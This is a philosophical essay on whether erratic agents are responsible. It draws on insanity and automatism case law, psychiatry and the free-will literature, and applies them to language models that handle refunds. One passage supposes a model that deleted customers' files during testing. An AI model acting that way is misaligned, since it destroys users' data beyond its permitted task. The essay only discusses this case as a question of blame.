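| Bert, who fails whenever a letter mentions a lawyer | Answerable | Answerable, except for those letters if he must be able to see the actual reason | Exempt for those letters, unless he could have passed them on |
| Clara, who follows the policy about half the time | Exempt | Depends on whether she always grasps the policy | Depends on whether she could have followed it |
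| Viktor, who lies when it pays | Exempt | Answerable | Answerable |
| Fred, who would go out only in a fire | Exempt | Answerable, though not to blame | Exempt for staying at home |

A failure rate is the easiest of these to measure, but it gives a plainly wrong answer about Viktor. It also depends on what work the agent is doing. Bert fails on 5% of the general post, but if the shop moves him to the complaints department, where every letter mentions a lawyer, he will fail on all of it. The rule would then exempt him, even though his abilities will not have changed.

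Looking for a pattern deals with Viktor's case, but it is easy to look only at the agent's mistakes. Anna's mistakes have no pattern, yet she is competent because everything else she does fits the policy. The number of failures is useful evidence only when the failures follow no reasons, as with the new clerk. Fischer and Ravizza's version also has the weakness Mele found, because it requires a pattern in the reasons the agent recognises but almost nothing of how the agent then acts.

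The rule about fair opportunity gives the most plausible verdicts, because the other two only provide evidence about whether the agent had a fair opportunity. It can also take into account that Bert had a colleague who would gladly have taken his difficult letters. But it is the hardest rule to apply. Nobody can observe what Clara could have done last Thursday, and to reach a verdict, a court needs some rule about whether repeated misconduct is evidence of a disorder at all.

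Unlike a court, Clara's manager can give her a better opportunity to follow the policy and see what happens. He might give her a one-page checklist and ask her to tick each step before she sends a letter. If she then follows the policy nearly every time, she was able to follow it all along with a little help, and he can reasonably expect her to use the checklist and blame her if she throws it away. If she ticks every box and still ignores the policy half the time, and nobody can find anything she gains by it, he has a much better reason to stop expecting her to get refunds right than her failure rate alone.

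## Human cases from law and psychiatry

Clara's manager can give her a checklist and see whether she does better, but a criminal court has to judge a single incident that nobody can repeat. The defendant often says he remembers nothing about it. In English law and the systems that grew out of it, the court has three main options. It can convict him, acquit him outright because he acted involuntarily (a defence called automatism), or find that he was insane, which also spares him punishment but allows the state to detain or supervise him.

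The test for insanity is named after Daniel M'Naghten, whose trial prompted it in 1843. A defendant must show that a "disease of the mind" left him unable to know what he was doing, or to know that it was wrong. Anyone who acts while unconscious doesn't know what he is doing, so the verdict depends on whether the judge calls the cause a disease of the mind. Nagesh (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Insane and Non-Insane Automatism in Criminal Law*, points out that the legal idea of insanity is far broader than the medical one. A plain acquittal works rather like an excuse, since the defendant goes home and nobody need expect less of him. An insanity verdict is closer to a temporary exemption, and it can lead to years in hospital.

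### Violence that is likely to recur

In December 1960 George Bratty strangled Josephine Fitzsimmons, a family friend. He told the police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. The only cause his doctors could suggest was psychomotor epilepsy, and a specialist for the Crown thought that extremely unlikely. The trial judge let the jury consider insanity but not automatism, and they rejected insanity and convicted him of murder. In *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, dismissed his appeal. His lawyers had offered only a disease of the mind to explain the blackout, so once the jury had rejected that, there was no evidence of a blackout from any other cause.

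Whether a defence is classed as insanity or automatism matters partly because the burden of proof differs. A defendant who pleads insanity must prove it on the balance of probabilities. One who pleads automatism needs only some evidence, usually medical, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he acted voluntarily. Reasonable doubt on that point is therefore enough to acquit a man who had been hit on the head, but a man with epilepsy can still be convicted because his defence is classed as insanity.

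Lord Denning, one of the judges, went further than the case required and compared two earlier defendants. Stanley Charlson, a devoted father, hit his ten-year-old son on the head with a hammer and threw him into a river, possibly because of a brain tumour. The jury considered only automatism and acquitted him. Kemp, an equally devoted husband, attacked his wife with a hammer while hardened arteries had left him unaware of what he was doing. His judge asked the jury to consider insanity, and they found him "guilty but insane". Denning preferred the second result. In his view, any mental disorder that had shown itself in violence and was "prone to recur" was a disease of the mind, because an outright acquittal would mean the man was "let at large to do it again".

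Neither man seems to have been more to blame than the other. Under Denning's test, whether a defendant receives a plain acquittal or the insanity verdict depends on what he may do next.

Denning also saw a record of repeated acts as a way to test a defendant's claim that he had not known what he was doing. He thought the prosecution should have been free to ask a burglar who made this claim about his previous burglaries, although an appeal court had ruled otherwise. Such a record may point to illness, but it may also suggest that the man knew what he was doing.

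### Insulin, epilepsy and sleep

It is hard to predict whether violence will recur, and English judges have relied more on whether its cause lay inside or outside the defendant. The traditional reason, according to Nagesh, is that internal causes are more likely to recur, so the court may need the wider powers that follow an insanity verdict.

Quick, a nurse with diabetes, assaulted a patient. By his own account, he had taken his insulin that morning, drunk alcohol and eaten little, and he remembered nothing of the attack. He pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that this amounted to a defence of insanity. In *Regina v Quick* (1973), the Court of Appeal held that the judge was wrong. It attributed the disturbance of Quick's mind to the insulin, an external factor, rather than to the diabetes, so the jury should have been allowed to consider automatism. In *R v Hennessy* (1989), the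 same court considered the case of a diabetic who took a car after failing to take his insulin, upset because his wife had left him. The court held that the disease itself was the cause, so the only defence open to him was insanity.

So too much insulin can lead to an acquittal, while too little can lead to a finding of insanity. This difference seems unlikely to reflect how blameworthy the defendants are, or even how dangerous, since a man who forgets to eat after taking insulin may well forget again.

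Sullivan kicked a man during an epileptic seizure, and his trial judge allowed him only the insanity defence. The House of Lords agreed in *Regina v Sullivan*. Lord Diplock said it made no difference whether the impairment was permanent or "transient and intermittent", as long as it was present at the time of the act. It therefore didn't help Sullivan that he may have been entirely reasonable between seizures. Impairment caused by a blow to the head or an anaesthetic could still support a plain acquittal. Diplock's reason was that the purpose of the legislation since 1800 had been to protect society against a recurrence of the dangerous conduct.

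The Canadian case of Kenneth Parks challenged both tests. Early on 24 May 1987 Parks, aged 23, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and confessed. He had got on very well with his mother-in-law, who called him a "gentle giant". Five medical experts, some of them sceptical at first, examined the evidence and concluded that he had been sleepwalking. They said that sleepwalking was not an illness, and one called the risk of another violent episode "infinitesimal". The prosecution called nobody to contradict them, and the jury acquitted him.

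The Supreme Court of Canada upheld a sleepwalker's acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992). Justice La Forest found the internal cause test unhelpful for sleepwalking. Stress and lack of sleep are ordinary parts of waking life, but a sleeping person can't consciously resist them, so they might count as external causes, much like a blow to the head. He treated the likelihood of recurrence as only one factor, because a severe disorder may make someone legally insane even if it will never return.

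Chief Justice Lamer agreed with the acquittal but worried about simply setting Parks free, because the chance of his killing anyone in his sleep had been infinitesimal before that night too. Lamer wanted the trial judge to consider an order, such as one requiring Parks to report to a sleep specialist. Most of his colleagues refused because such an order would have to last for life, only Parks's family could monitor it, and it would restrict the liberty of a man the courts had just acquitted.

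An English court had reached the opposite verdict on similar facts a year earlier. Burgess hit a friend on the head with a video recorder, apparently while asleep, and the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of insanity, calling his condition an internal disorder that might recur. The medical evidence differed because Burgess's own expert had described the sleepwalking as pathological. Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complain that the Canadian judges wasted an opportunity to clarify the test. In *The defence of insanity*, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls the case law on automatism "incoherent" and says the label "insane" is simply wrong for people with epilepsy. The commission plans a reform project but is waiting for the resources to start it.

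### Drivers who know they may black out

Recurrence counts against a defendant in a different way when he knows about it. In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure at the wheel in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four schoolgirls. He could not have steered away once the seizure began. New York's highest court nevertheless held in 1956 that prosecutors could charge him with causing the deaths by criminally negligent driving, because he knew he was subject to seizures and chose to drive alone. (It ordered a new trial because the first jury had heard evidence from a doctor that should have stayed confidential.)

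The court blamed Decina for getting into the car. If this had been his first seizure, he would probably have had a complete excuse, because there would have been no earlier decision to blame. Similarly, the judges in Quick's case said that a diabetic could not rely on an incapacity he should have foreseen, such as one caused by skipping meals while taking insulin.

Judge Desmond dissented in Decina's case. He argued that if the fault lay in driving at all, a driver prone to seizures was guilty every time he drove, whether or not anybody got hurt, and nobody could say how many other medical conditions the rule would cover. His objection shows how much the driver's fault depends on the size of the risk. A man who has weekly seizures shouldn't drive, but one whose last seizure was fifteen years ago may be taking no more risk than a driver with a slightly weak heart.

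This kind of knowledge differs from the record that worried Lord Denning. Sullivan faced detention because of his seizures, whether or not he could have done anything about them, while Decina faced punishment because he could have chosen not to drive.

### Why courts accept excuses at all

If judges cared only about safety, they might as well lock up all those who cause serious harm, whatever they knew or intended. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why most people would hate to live under such a system. He first rejects two common explanations for why the law excuses people. One is that courts should punish only moral guilt, but many crimes, such as breaking a state monopoly on road transport, need not be immoral apart from the law. The other, which Hart takes from Jeremy Bentham, is that punishing a madman is a waste of suffering because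 threats can't deter him. Hart replies that punishing him might still deter sane people who hope to fake madness.

Hart explains criminal excuses by comparing them with the rules about wills and contracts. A will signed by mistake or under threat is invalid because it doesn't give effect to a real choice. Criminal law should likewise be a "choosing system", in which people can find out the penalties for certain acts and then decide. Without excuses, "a collision alone would land us in jail", and nobody could predict from his own character and plans whether he would go to jail. Excuses protect the individual against society's demand for safety, and Hart would keep them even if they made the law's threats less effective.

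Hart's argument supports the ruling against Decina fairly well, because Decina could have avoided the risk of prison by not driving. It also explains why nobody should punish Sullivan for a seizure, but it does much less to justify detaining him. Hart warned against a society like the one in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, where officials send people with criminal tendencies away for a cure. An insanity verdict based on the risk of recurrence is uncomfortably similar. Hart also limited his argument to legal responsibility, so friends and colleagues need another reason to accept each other's excuses.

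### Mania

Psychiatrists see many people whose conduct changes from one month to the next. In a manic episode, which typically lasts a week or more, a person has an abnormally high or irritable mood, a lot of energy and little need for sleep, and may spend recklessly or take sexual and financial risks. Many people with bipolar disorder are reliable between episodes. The colleague with the key is therefore one of the easier cases for a temporary exemption, provided that the mania caused what he did.

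The M'Naghten test fits mania poorly. A manic man who gives away his savings usually knows what he is doing and may know that his family will suffer, but he has lost much of his power to weigh this or to stop. Theories that require self-control for responsibility can exempt him, while a court that asks only about knowledge may not. Still, a diagnosis doesn't show that every unkind remark in a bad week came from the illness, and some people in milder episodes can still respond when a friend objects.

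Decina's case suggests another reason to hold the colleague responsible. Suppose he has had six episodes, each after he stopped taking lithium, and he stops again. He seems to be at fault for stopping, but the decision may already be a symptom, since early mania often feels like excellent health. It may also be a reasonable attempt to avoid real harm from the drug's unpleasant side effects. Some patients write instructions while well, asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse. Supporters see this as a way to take responsibility in advance. Critics object that the person refusing treatment is as real as the one who wrote the instructions.

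### Several personalities and one defendant

Someone with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. In one state, the person may do things that they would never do, and don't remember doing, in another. Some psychologists think that suggestions from therapists and popular stories help to produce these states.

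In 1982 an Ohio appeal court ruled on the case of Robin Grimsley, who said that a personality called Jennifer had been in control when she drove drunk. The court held that only one person had driven the car, and that it didn't matter which personality was in control as long as that personality was conscious and acted voluntarily. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the lawyer Stephen Behnke defended a similar rule, under which courts apply the ordinary tests of responsibility to the personality in control at the time.

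Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, thinks this can punish the innocent, since the state can't imprison Jennifer without imprisoning Robin. She would generally excuse people with the disorder unless all their personalities went along with the crime. Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews agree that such people are often not responsible, but they think each is one person rather than several people sharing a body. In their view, the disorder prevents that person from controlling her conduct over time, because she can't remember or carry through what she decided in another state.

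Kennett and Matthews's account is the most helpful of these for erratic agents in general, because it depends on whether decisions made in one state can govern conduct in another, not on how many selves there are. But it may excuse too much. If Jennifer knew that she was drunk and dangerous, she may still have had a reason not to drive, and the ability not to, even without any link to Robin's resolutions.

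### Responsibility without blame

Borderline personality disorder involves unstable relationships, moods and self-image, and often impulsive acts, including self-harm. Unlike people with mania, people with this disorder usually have no long stretch of steady conduct to compare with their bad days. Staff who treat them can easily swing between saying that these patients can't help it and being furious with them.

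The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has worked in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders, thinks staff should hold patients responsible for harmful behavior without angrily blaming them. Treatment asks patients to stop hurting themselves or others, which makes sense only if they have some choice and control. A patient who breaks an agreed rule by threatening someone may therefore have to explain himself to the group and accept a consequence settled in advance. But the staff try not to respond with hostility or contempt, which can drive patients out of treatment or back to harming themselves. Pickard allows that a patient may deserve blame, but she wants staff to give up the angry feeling of being entitled to inflict it. She says that attention to the patient's past, often one of abuse or neglect, helps them do so.

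Strawson's followers can object that giving up resentment amounts to taking the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as something to be managed. Pickard replies that the staff ask people for their reasons and expect them to keep agreements, which nobody would do with something they were merely managing. That seems right, though the approach is easier to practise in a clinic with trained staff and regular meetings than in a marriage.

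Others doubt how much control the patients have. The philosopher Daphne Brandenburg compares the clinicians' attitude with the way parents nurture abilities that a child has only in part. On that reading, staff sometimes hold patients to demands they can't yet fully meet, to help them develop the ability. Pickard's evidence of control is that many patients change their behaviour when they have good enough reasons and support. This is better evidence than Fred's response to a fire, because the reasons are ordinary ones. But success after a year of therapy doesn't prove that the patient could have done as well on the first day.

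### The influence of ordinary settings

People with no disorder also behave very differently from one setting to another. Brink's *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* describes an experiment in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they were early, 63% helped him, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. In Stanley Milgram's original obedience experiment, 62.5% of the volunteers kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum, because an experimenter politely insisted.

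David Brink, who wrote with Nelkin about fair opportunity, sees little reason to conclude from such results that the late students were unable to help. He argues that if people were responsible only when they used their capacities well, every wrongdoer would have an excuse. Being late does not stop a student from seeing that a man looks ill. Many of Milgram's volunteers were visibly distressed as they obeyed, which suggests that they recognised a reason to stop. Brink makes an exception for settings that damage the capacity itself, as the heat of battle can.

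The experiments are also limited as evidence about erratic individuals. The figures for the students compare groups in different conditions, so they don't show what any one student would have done with ten more minutes. Even if they did, a student strongly affected by the setting might still have been able to resist it. Viktor, who lied for commissions, was also highly sensitive to his setting.

### Whom a test of capacity leaves out

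All these approaches depend on what a person is able to do. The philosopher Mich Ciurria, whose objection to such tests appeared in Biopolitical Philosophy, argues that other people push disabled and neurodivergent people out of the moral community, through unemployment, prison and forced treatment, and that philosophers then describe the result as a fact about impairment. Ciurria rejects the suggestion in Strawson's list of exemptions that these people are naturally outside it. Ciurria also draws on August Gorman, who thinks Strawson's pity for exempt people dehumanises them, and on Virgil Murthy, an addict and philosopher, who complains that theorists use addicts as case studies instead of listening to them. Ciurria asks such theorists, "why not ask us about our agency?"

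The insanity verdict for epilepsy shows the harm a label can do. Sullivan could be a competent adult on nearly every day of his life and still leave court labelled insane. Pickard's clinic, where patients answer for themselves, avoids some of this harm. So does any test based on a particular act instead of a diagnosis.

Ciurria would go much further. She prefers accounts that base moral standing on relationships, some of which include children, animals and even rivers. But a man who kills during a psychotic episode has a strong interest in the court finding out what he was able to understand. If the judges dropped that question out of respect for his agency, they might send him to prison. It seems better to keep the question but stop treating the answer as a verdict on his general worth. It also seems better to give weight to what he says about his own control, though courts have good reason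 to want other evidence too, as with Bratty's blackout.

### Applying the cases to machines

A shop that stops using a model for refunds because it will probably fail again is doing roughly what Lord Denning wanted hospitals to do when he said they should detain people whose violent disorders were prone to recur. The shop can do this without deciding whether the model was to blame. Nobody can infer from Bratty or Sullivan that frequent failures make a machine more or less blameworthy, because the judges were weighing public danger, which is separate from guilt, as it was for Frankfurt's disease carrier.

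Decina's case does concern blame, and it resembles that of a developer who releases a model without a safeguard after seeing it delete customers' files in testing. The model itself would be in Decina's position only if its context included a record of those failures and it could avoid the risk, for instance by passing the task to a person.

The distinction between internal and external causes works no better for models than for sleepwalkers. A bad reply can have both an external cause, such as a misleading sentence in a customer's document, and an internal one, the model's tendency to follow that sentence. An engineer needs to know both, and classifying the failure as internal or external does not determine who is responsible for it.

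Human defendants also have interests that make judges hesitate to restrict them. The Canadian judges declined to impose lifelong conditions on Parks partly because he had a life to rebuild, and Hart wanted excuses because people need to plan their lives around their own choices. If a model has no such life, restricting it requires much less justification than restricting Parks did, but Hart's reason for excusing it would not apply either.

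## Arguments that chance or lack of will already exempts a machine

The differences between Anna's rare slips, Bert's blind spot and Clara's disorder matter for language models only if a model can be answerable for anything. Some philosophers think it can't, either because its replies are a matter of chance or because it has no will, good or ill. If either argument works, a model that failed once in a million replies would be as exempt as one that failed every other time.

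### One decision, replayed a thousand times

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen devised the best-known argument from chance, and he devised it for people. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), he supposes that Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth, that nothing determines her choice in advance, and that she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a minute earlier and lets events run again, and does this a thousand times. Sometimes Alice lies and sometimes she doesn't. In the passage reproduced in *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012), she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and after a thousand the figures are 493 and 508. (The totals are one too high, presumably because he counts the original choice.)

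As the ratio of outcomes across the replays settles, the choice starts to look like a coin toss. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, quote van Inwagen's remark that anyone who had watched 726 replays would face the "inescapable impression" that the next would be due to chance. The original choice was no different from the replays, so it was due to chance too. Van Inwagen still believes in free will, but since he also thinks determinism rules it out, he concludes that free will is a mystery.

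Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, objects to the assumption that the ratio would settle down. The law of large numbers guarantees this for a coin because the probability of heads is the same on every toss. But van Inwagen was trying to establish that Alice's choice has a fixed probability, so he can't assume it. Nobody can replay a human decision to check, and his story is consistent with Alice lying in the first replay, telling the truth in the next nine, lying in the next ninety, telling the truth in the next nine hundred, and so on. Lies would then make up 10% of the total after ten replays, 91% after a hundred and about 9% after a thousand, and the figure would never settle.

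Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts this objection but thinks Alice's choice still has odds, because her reasons must have some influence on it. If she is rational and sees a much stronger case for honesty, her reasons make honesty more likely without guaranteeing it. Van Inwagen's worry then returns, because it only requires that one choice be likelier than the other before she makes it, even if the odds have no exact number.

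Other philosophers accept the odds but deny that they undermine free will. According to Bernáth and Tőzsér, some libertarians (who think that people have free will and that it requires undetermined choices) would accept that a free decision could end with the roll of a tiny "dice" in the brain, as long as the agent's own beliefs, desires and character caused the roll in the right way. Others say that the agent settles the outcome of each choice. Bernáth and Tőzsér reply that an agent who settled every outcome would also settle the ratio of outcomes, so the odds would explain nothing.

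### Where a model's randomness comes from

Buchak's objection doesn't hold for a language model, because the model's runs can be repeated and its odds are known. An engineer can ask the model that gives "Yes" a 10% chance when a customer wants to return a coat after forty days the same question a thousand times. The software draws with the same probabilities each time, so the law of large numbers applies. The engineer should expect about a hundred replies that open with "Yes", and in about nineteen of every twenty such tests the count will fall between 81 and 119.

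These runs differ from van Inwagen's replays, however, because an engineer who asks the question again with fresh numbers has changed part of the situation. The software normally gets its "random" numbers from a generator, a small program that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. If God rewound the universe, the generator would return to the same point in its sequence, and the customer would get the same reply every time. As Todd (2018) notes, determinism implies that every replay in the rollback story has the same result. So the replies of an ordinary model are not undetermined in van Inwagen's sense, and his argument doesn't apply to them. A developer could replace the generator with a physical source of true randomness, but it is hard to believe that this would change whether the model was answerable for anything.

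The generator is also separate from the trained network, which only supplies the odds. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo imagines two devices that are useful for comparison. The first uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one when a gambler turns a key. She decides whether to turn the key, but which lamp lights isn't up to her. The second, which scientists have hidden in her brain, scrambles her deliberation just before she decides, so that she is equally likely to turn the key or leave it. Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly explain how an ordinary undetermined choice differs from such random outcomes.

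A model's random number generator is outside the network, as the lamp machine is outside the gambler. But the draw preserves the odds the network sets, so "No" remains nine times as likely as "Yes". In that respect the draw is more like the dice in the brain, whose odds depend on the agent's own states. If a model had beliefs and desires, a weighted draw at the last step would not obviously stop its replies from depending on them.

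Chance can't be what exempts a model, because an engineer can remove it by setting the software to pick the most likely word every time. The model will then refuse the coat whenever anyone asks in those words. If chance had been the only ground for exempting it, changing that setting would have made it a responsible agent, which is implausible. Chance doesn't exempt people either. Sripada's Fei has an excuse for her four random errors, but one would still expect her to get the other trials right. An unlucky draw might be a similar excuse for one reply, but it could not excuse the model's conduct in general, and it leaves open who should answer for the odds of such a reply.

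### Keshet's argument that models cannot choose

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, connects chance with the lack of a will. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
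3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and that capacity, so they lack free will.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. When a woman sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog and means something to her. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it that way. If there were no dog, the woman would be mistaken, whereas a thermometer that showed 22°C in a 15°C room would only have malfunctioned. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and thinks a model's is derived too.

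To support the first premise, he contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment. The premise is plausible as a claim about what kind of agent can be responsible, but much less plausible as a claim that every blameworthy act must express a commitment, because Tom's failure to drive Ruth to the clinic expressed none. Tom still meets the weaker requirement on agents, since he can make a promise, see that he has broken it and admit it.

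Half of the second premise is also attractive, because someone who could never regard an action as their own could hardly apologise for it. The requirement of intrinsic intentionality is harder to assess. Keshet explains it as a kind of meaning that exists for the subject, and it isn't clear what would count as evidence of this in anything but a human or an animal.

The conclusion follows from the other premises alone, but the third commits Keshet to a view about chance. He says free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, not on whether those actions were determined.

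The argument then depends almost entirely on the fourth premise. Keshet supports it by arguing that training teaches a model only statistical regularities in the use of words. He draws on John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. He thinks models that also process images or sound do little better, because text dominates their output.

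Keshet says that sampling plays no part in training, but this description is incomplete. When developers train a model by reward, the model must first produce outputs to be rewarded, normally by sampling. A model connected to tools also receives the results of its actions, such as an error message from a program it has just run. Both facts make the picture of a closed circle of words less accurate than it was for earlier systems, though they don't prove that words mean anything to a model.

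Keshet's argument faces a more general difficulty, because he allows intrinsic intentionality to have a physical basis. A complete account of someone's brain in terms of cells and signals wouldn't mention meaning, but it wouldn't show that the person's thoughts were about nothing. For the same reason, an account of a network in terms of probabilities doesn't show that it lacks intentionality. Keshet needs a further reason to think that brains can have intrinsic intentionality and networks can't.

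Keshet is right that randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", and this is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model must be choosing because it gives different replies to the same question. But it does not follow that something which samples can't choose. If the software always picked the likeliest word, Keshet's case against the model would be just as strong. And if a being with beliefs and commitments of its own made each decision by a weighted draw, with its reasons setting the weights, the lack of determinism would not make it unfree, by Keshet's third premise. If the draw occasionally went against its better judgement, it would be an unreliable agent much like Fei. So the claim about sampling cannot exempt a model without the claim about intentionality, which would exempt it with or without sampling.

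### Whether models respond to reasons

Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, as long as they act from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet argues that models fail this test too, because "statistical correlations" govern their behaviour. He gives no experimental evidence, although experiments could test part of this claim.

In the case of the coat, an engineer could test three changes to the text separately. She could raise the shop's limit from thirty days to sixty, add that a sleeve has come off and that customers may return faulty goods at any time, or change only the customer's name. Suppose she ran each version a few hundred times and, to use invented figures, the share of "Yes" replies rose from 10% to about 95% with either of the first two changes but stayed at 10% with the new name. Each reply would still be a matter of chance, but the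 probability of a "Yes" would depend on the reasons in the text, as Schlosser expects the probability of Alice's choice to depend on her reasons.

A model that behaved like this could be responding to the policy even if it relied on learned correlations, provided they were correlations with what the policy says and not with the customer's name. Many models do learn the wrong correlations to some extent. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task was enough to make some models fail. Keshet also cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which reported that language models show stronger cognitive biases than people in moral decisions. But a model with biases can still respond to reasons, and people with biases are not exempt. Fischer and Ravizza would exempt a model only if the reasons it recognised formed no intelligible pattern, and a bias is usually intelligible.

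Keshet also gives the example of a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later, in a different context, justifies breaking them. He thinks it lacks the capacity to reconcile the two positions. An engineer could test this by putting both statements into one conversation, asking the model which it stands by, and then having it make a decision about a promise. If its decisions regularly matched its answers, it would have at least the outward ability to reconcile them.

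The example does point to a more serious problem, unrelated to randomness. A commitment has to govern what the agent does later. If the shop's model tells one customer at ten o'clock that it will never again promise a refund outside the policy, that normally has no effect on what it tells another at eleven. This is better support for Keshet's view that models cannot bear commitments than anything he says about sampling.

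Experiments of this kind can show whether a model's conduct changes with the reasons, but not whether the model recognises them as reasons, since a mechanism to which they meant nothing might produce the same replies. Keshet could make that objection, but he would again be relying on the claim about intentionality. The experiments would still be worth doing, because a model whose conduct didn't change with the reasons would fail the compatibilists' test whatever its words meant to it.

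### Three ways of being responsible

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues for exemption without relying on chance. He borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds. Attributability concerns an agent's character, which other people admire or disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of an agent's judgement, and typical responses are pride and regret. Accountability concerns how much regard an agent shows for others, who get angry when it shows too little. Someone can be responsible in one way and exempt in another. For example, Shoemaker thinks that psychopaths are exempt from accountability, but that people can still disdain their characters and ask for their reasons.

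Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt from all three kinds of responsibility. They care about nothing, so they have no character to admire, and any values they seem to stand for come from the people who made them. They can't form judgements or justify them. They also can't weigh other people's interests or see things from the point of view of someone they have harmed.

His examples include self-driving cars, medical diagnosis tools and Netflix recommendations. His view of answerability is now the most dated part of his argument. He thought that a machine could give only technical explanations of its outputs, whereas a justification has to appeal to standards outside the system. But if a customer asks a current language model why it refused to take back a coat, it will cite the shop's policy and may add that an exception would be unfair to other customers. This answer has the form of a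 justification, though it may not describe what caused the refusal. The engineer can partly check this by deleting the policy from the text the model is given. If the model still refuses just as often, the policy probably did not cause the refusal.

A model's values come from its makers, but this alone doesn't support the argument about character, since people get many of their values from their parents. Tollon's argument rests instead on the claim that a machine doesn't care about anything. For Shoemaker, people admire or disdain what an agent cares about and is committed to, and these things normally show in what the agent does over time. Inconsistency therefore has some importance, because even if a machine could care about things, one that behaved like Clara would give people very little basis for admiring or disdaining its character.

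Tollon says that an agent can be accountable only if it can appreciate that it has done wrong. He thinks machines fail this condition because none is conscious yet, and he leaves open whether one ever could be. Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, reach a similar conclusion from Strawson's account. They use "weak AI" for a system that imitates human behaviour but has no will or inner life, and "strong AI" for one that has both. In their view, weak AI is exempt however convincingly it responds when someone is angry with it, but strong AI with the right emotions could be responsible.

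Smith and Vickers define weak AI as having no will, so its exemption follows almost automatically. The difficult question is whether a particular system is weak or strong AI. They believed that no strong AI existed. They admit that nobody can look inside a machine to see whether it has a will, but point out that the same is true of a neighbour. They recommend going by what one can observe, with a healthy scepticism about machines.

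Smith and Vickers also adopt Hieronymi's idea that the ordinary capacities of a community set the standard for exemption, but they deny that the standard would change if weak AI became so common that its capacities were the ordinary ones. If 55% of the world's population were three years old or younger, they argue, it still wouldn't be appropriate to blame a three-year-old for murder. That is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with Hieronymi's drunk society, where expectations did fall to what most people could manage. Their account seems to exclude weak AI from the moral community because it lacks a will, which it would still lack if machines were in the majority.

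In a footnote, Smith and Vickers say they would equally accept that calling weak AI exempt is a category mistake, because nobody thinks a coffee table or an alarm clock needs an exemption. Heyndels made a similar point about puppets. A small child is exempt from a practice that she is growing into, and her parents treat her accordingly. If a model is more like an alarm clock, it is not even a marginal member of that practice, and comparisons with children and patients are misleading.

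### Agents without consciousness

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) argues that if engineers could give a robot any ability except consciousness, it could still be a moral agent, because none of the four capacities that moral agency most clearly requires depends on feeling anything.

The robot would have to be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People have many of these without any accompanying experience. Someone who takes a passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but doesn't usually feel anything in believing it. The robot would also need moral concepts. It could know that people want to avoid pain and that inflicting it is wrong without knowing how pain feels, just as a person who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough.

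To respond to moral reasons, the robot would have to notice, for example, that the quick way home would injure a bystander, count that as a reason against going that way, and take the longer route because of it. Finally, it would need moral understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out what to say about similar cases.

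The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must have some experience of pleasure and pain to understand what harm is. Semler replies that people understand wrongs they have never suffered. They can see why it matters that someone is a refugee, or why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, without knowing what it is like to be an octopus. But the people who understand these wrongs are all conscious and have felt some kind of pain, so the examples can't show that a being with no experience would understand them. Semler admits this and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. That seems fair, because Véliz would need to explain what a first small experience of pain adds to everything the robot already knows.

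Semler doesn't say that any existing AI system is a moral agent, and excludes simple chatbots. If the argument works, it removes one reason for exempting language models without showing that they are answerable. It also creates a difficulty for Keshet. If a belief is meaningful "for the subject" only when the subject is conscious, Semler's argument counts against Keshet's second premise. If a belief can be meaningful without consciousness, Keshet has to say what else is required and how anyone could tell that a network lacks it.

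Even if the robot is a moral agent, it might still be a mistake to resent it. Semler concedes that the argument may not hold under theories that give emotions a central role, such as Strawson's and Shoemaker's. In 2024 Antill went further and defended reactive attitudes towards agents that are not conscious. Tollon's own definition of regard partly supports this position, because it requires an agent to take other people's interests into account but doesn't mention feelings. If the robot noticed the bystander, gave the injury no weight and took the quick route, it would have treated the bystander with indifference, which is one of the things Strawson thought people resent.

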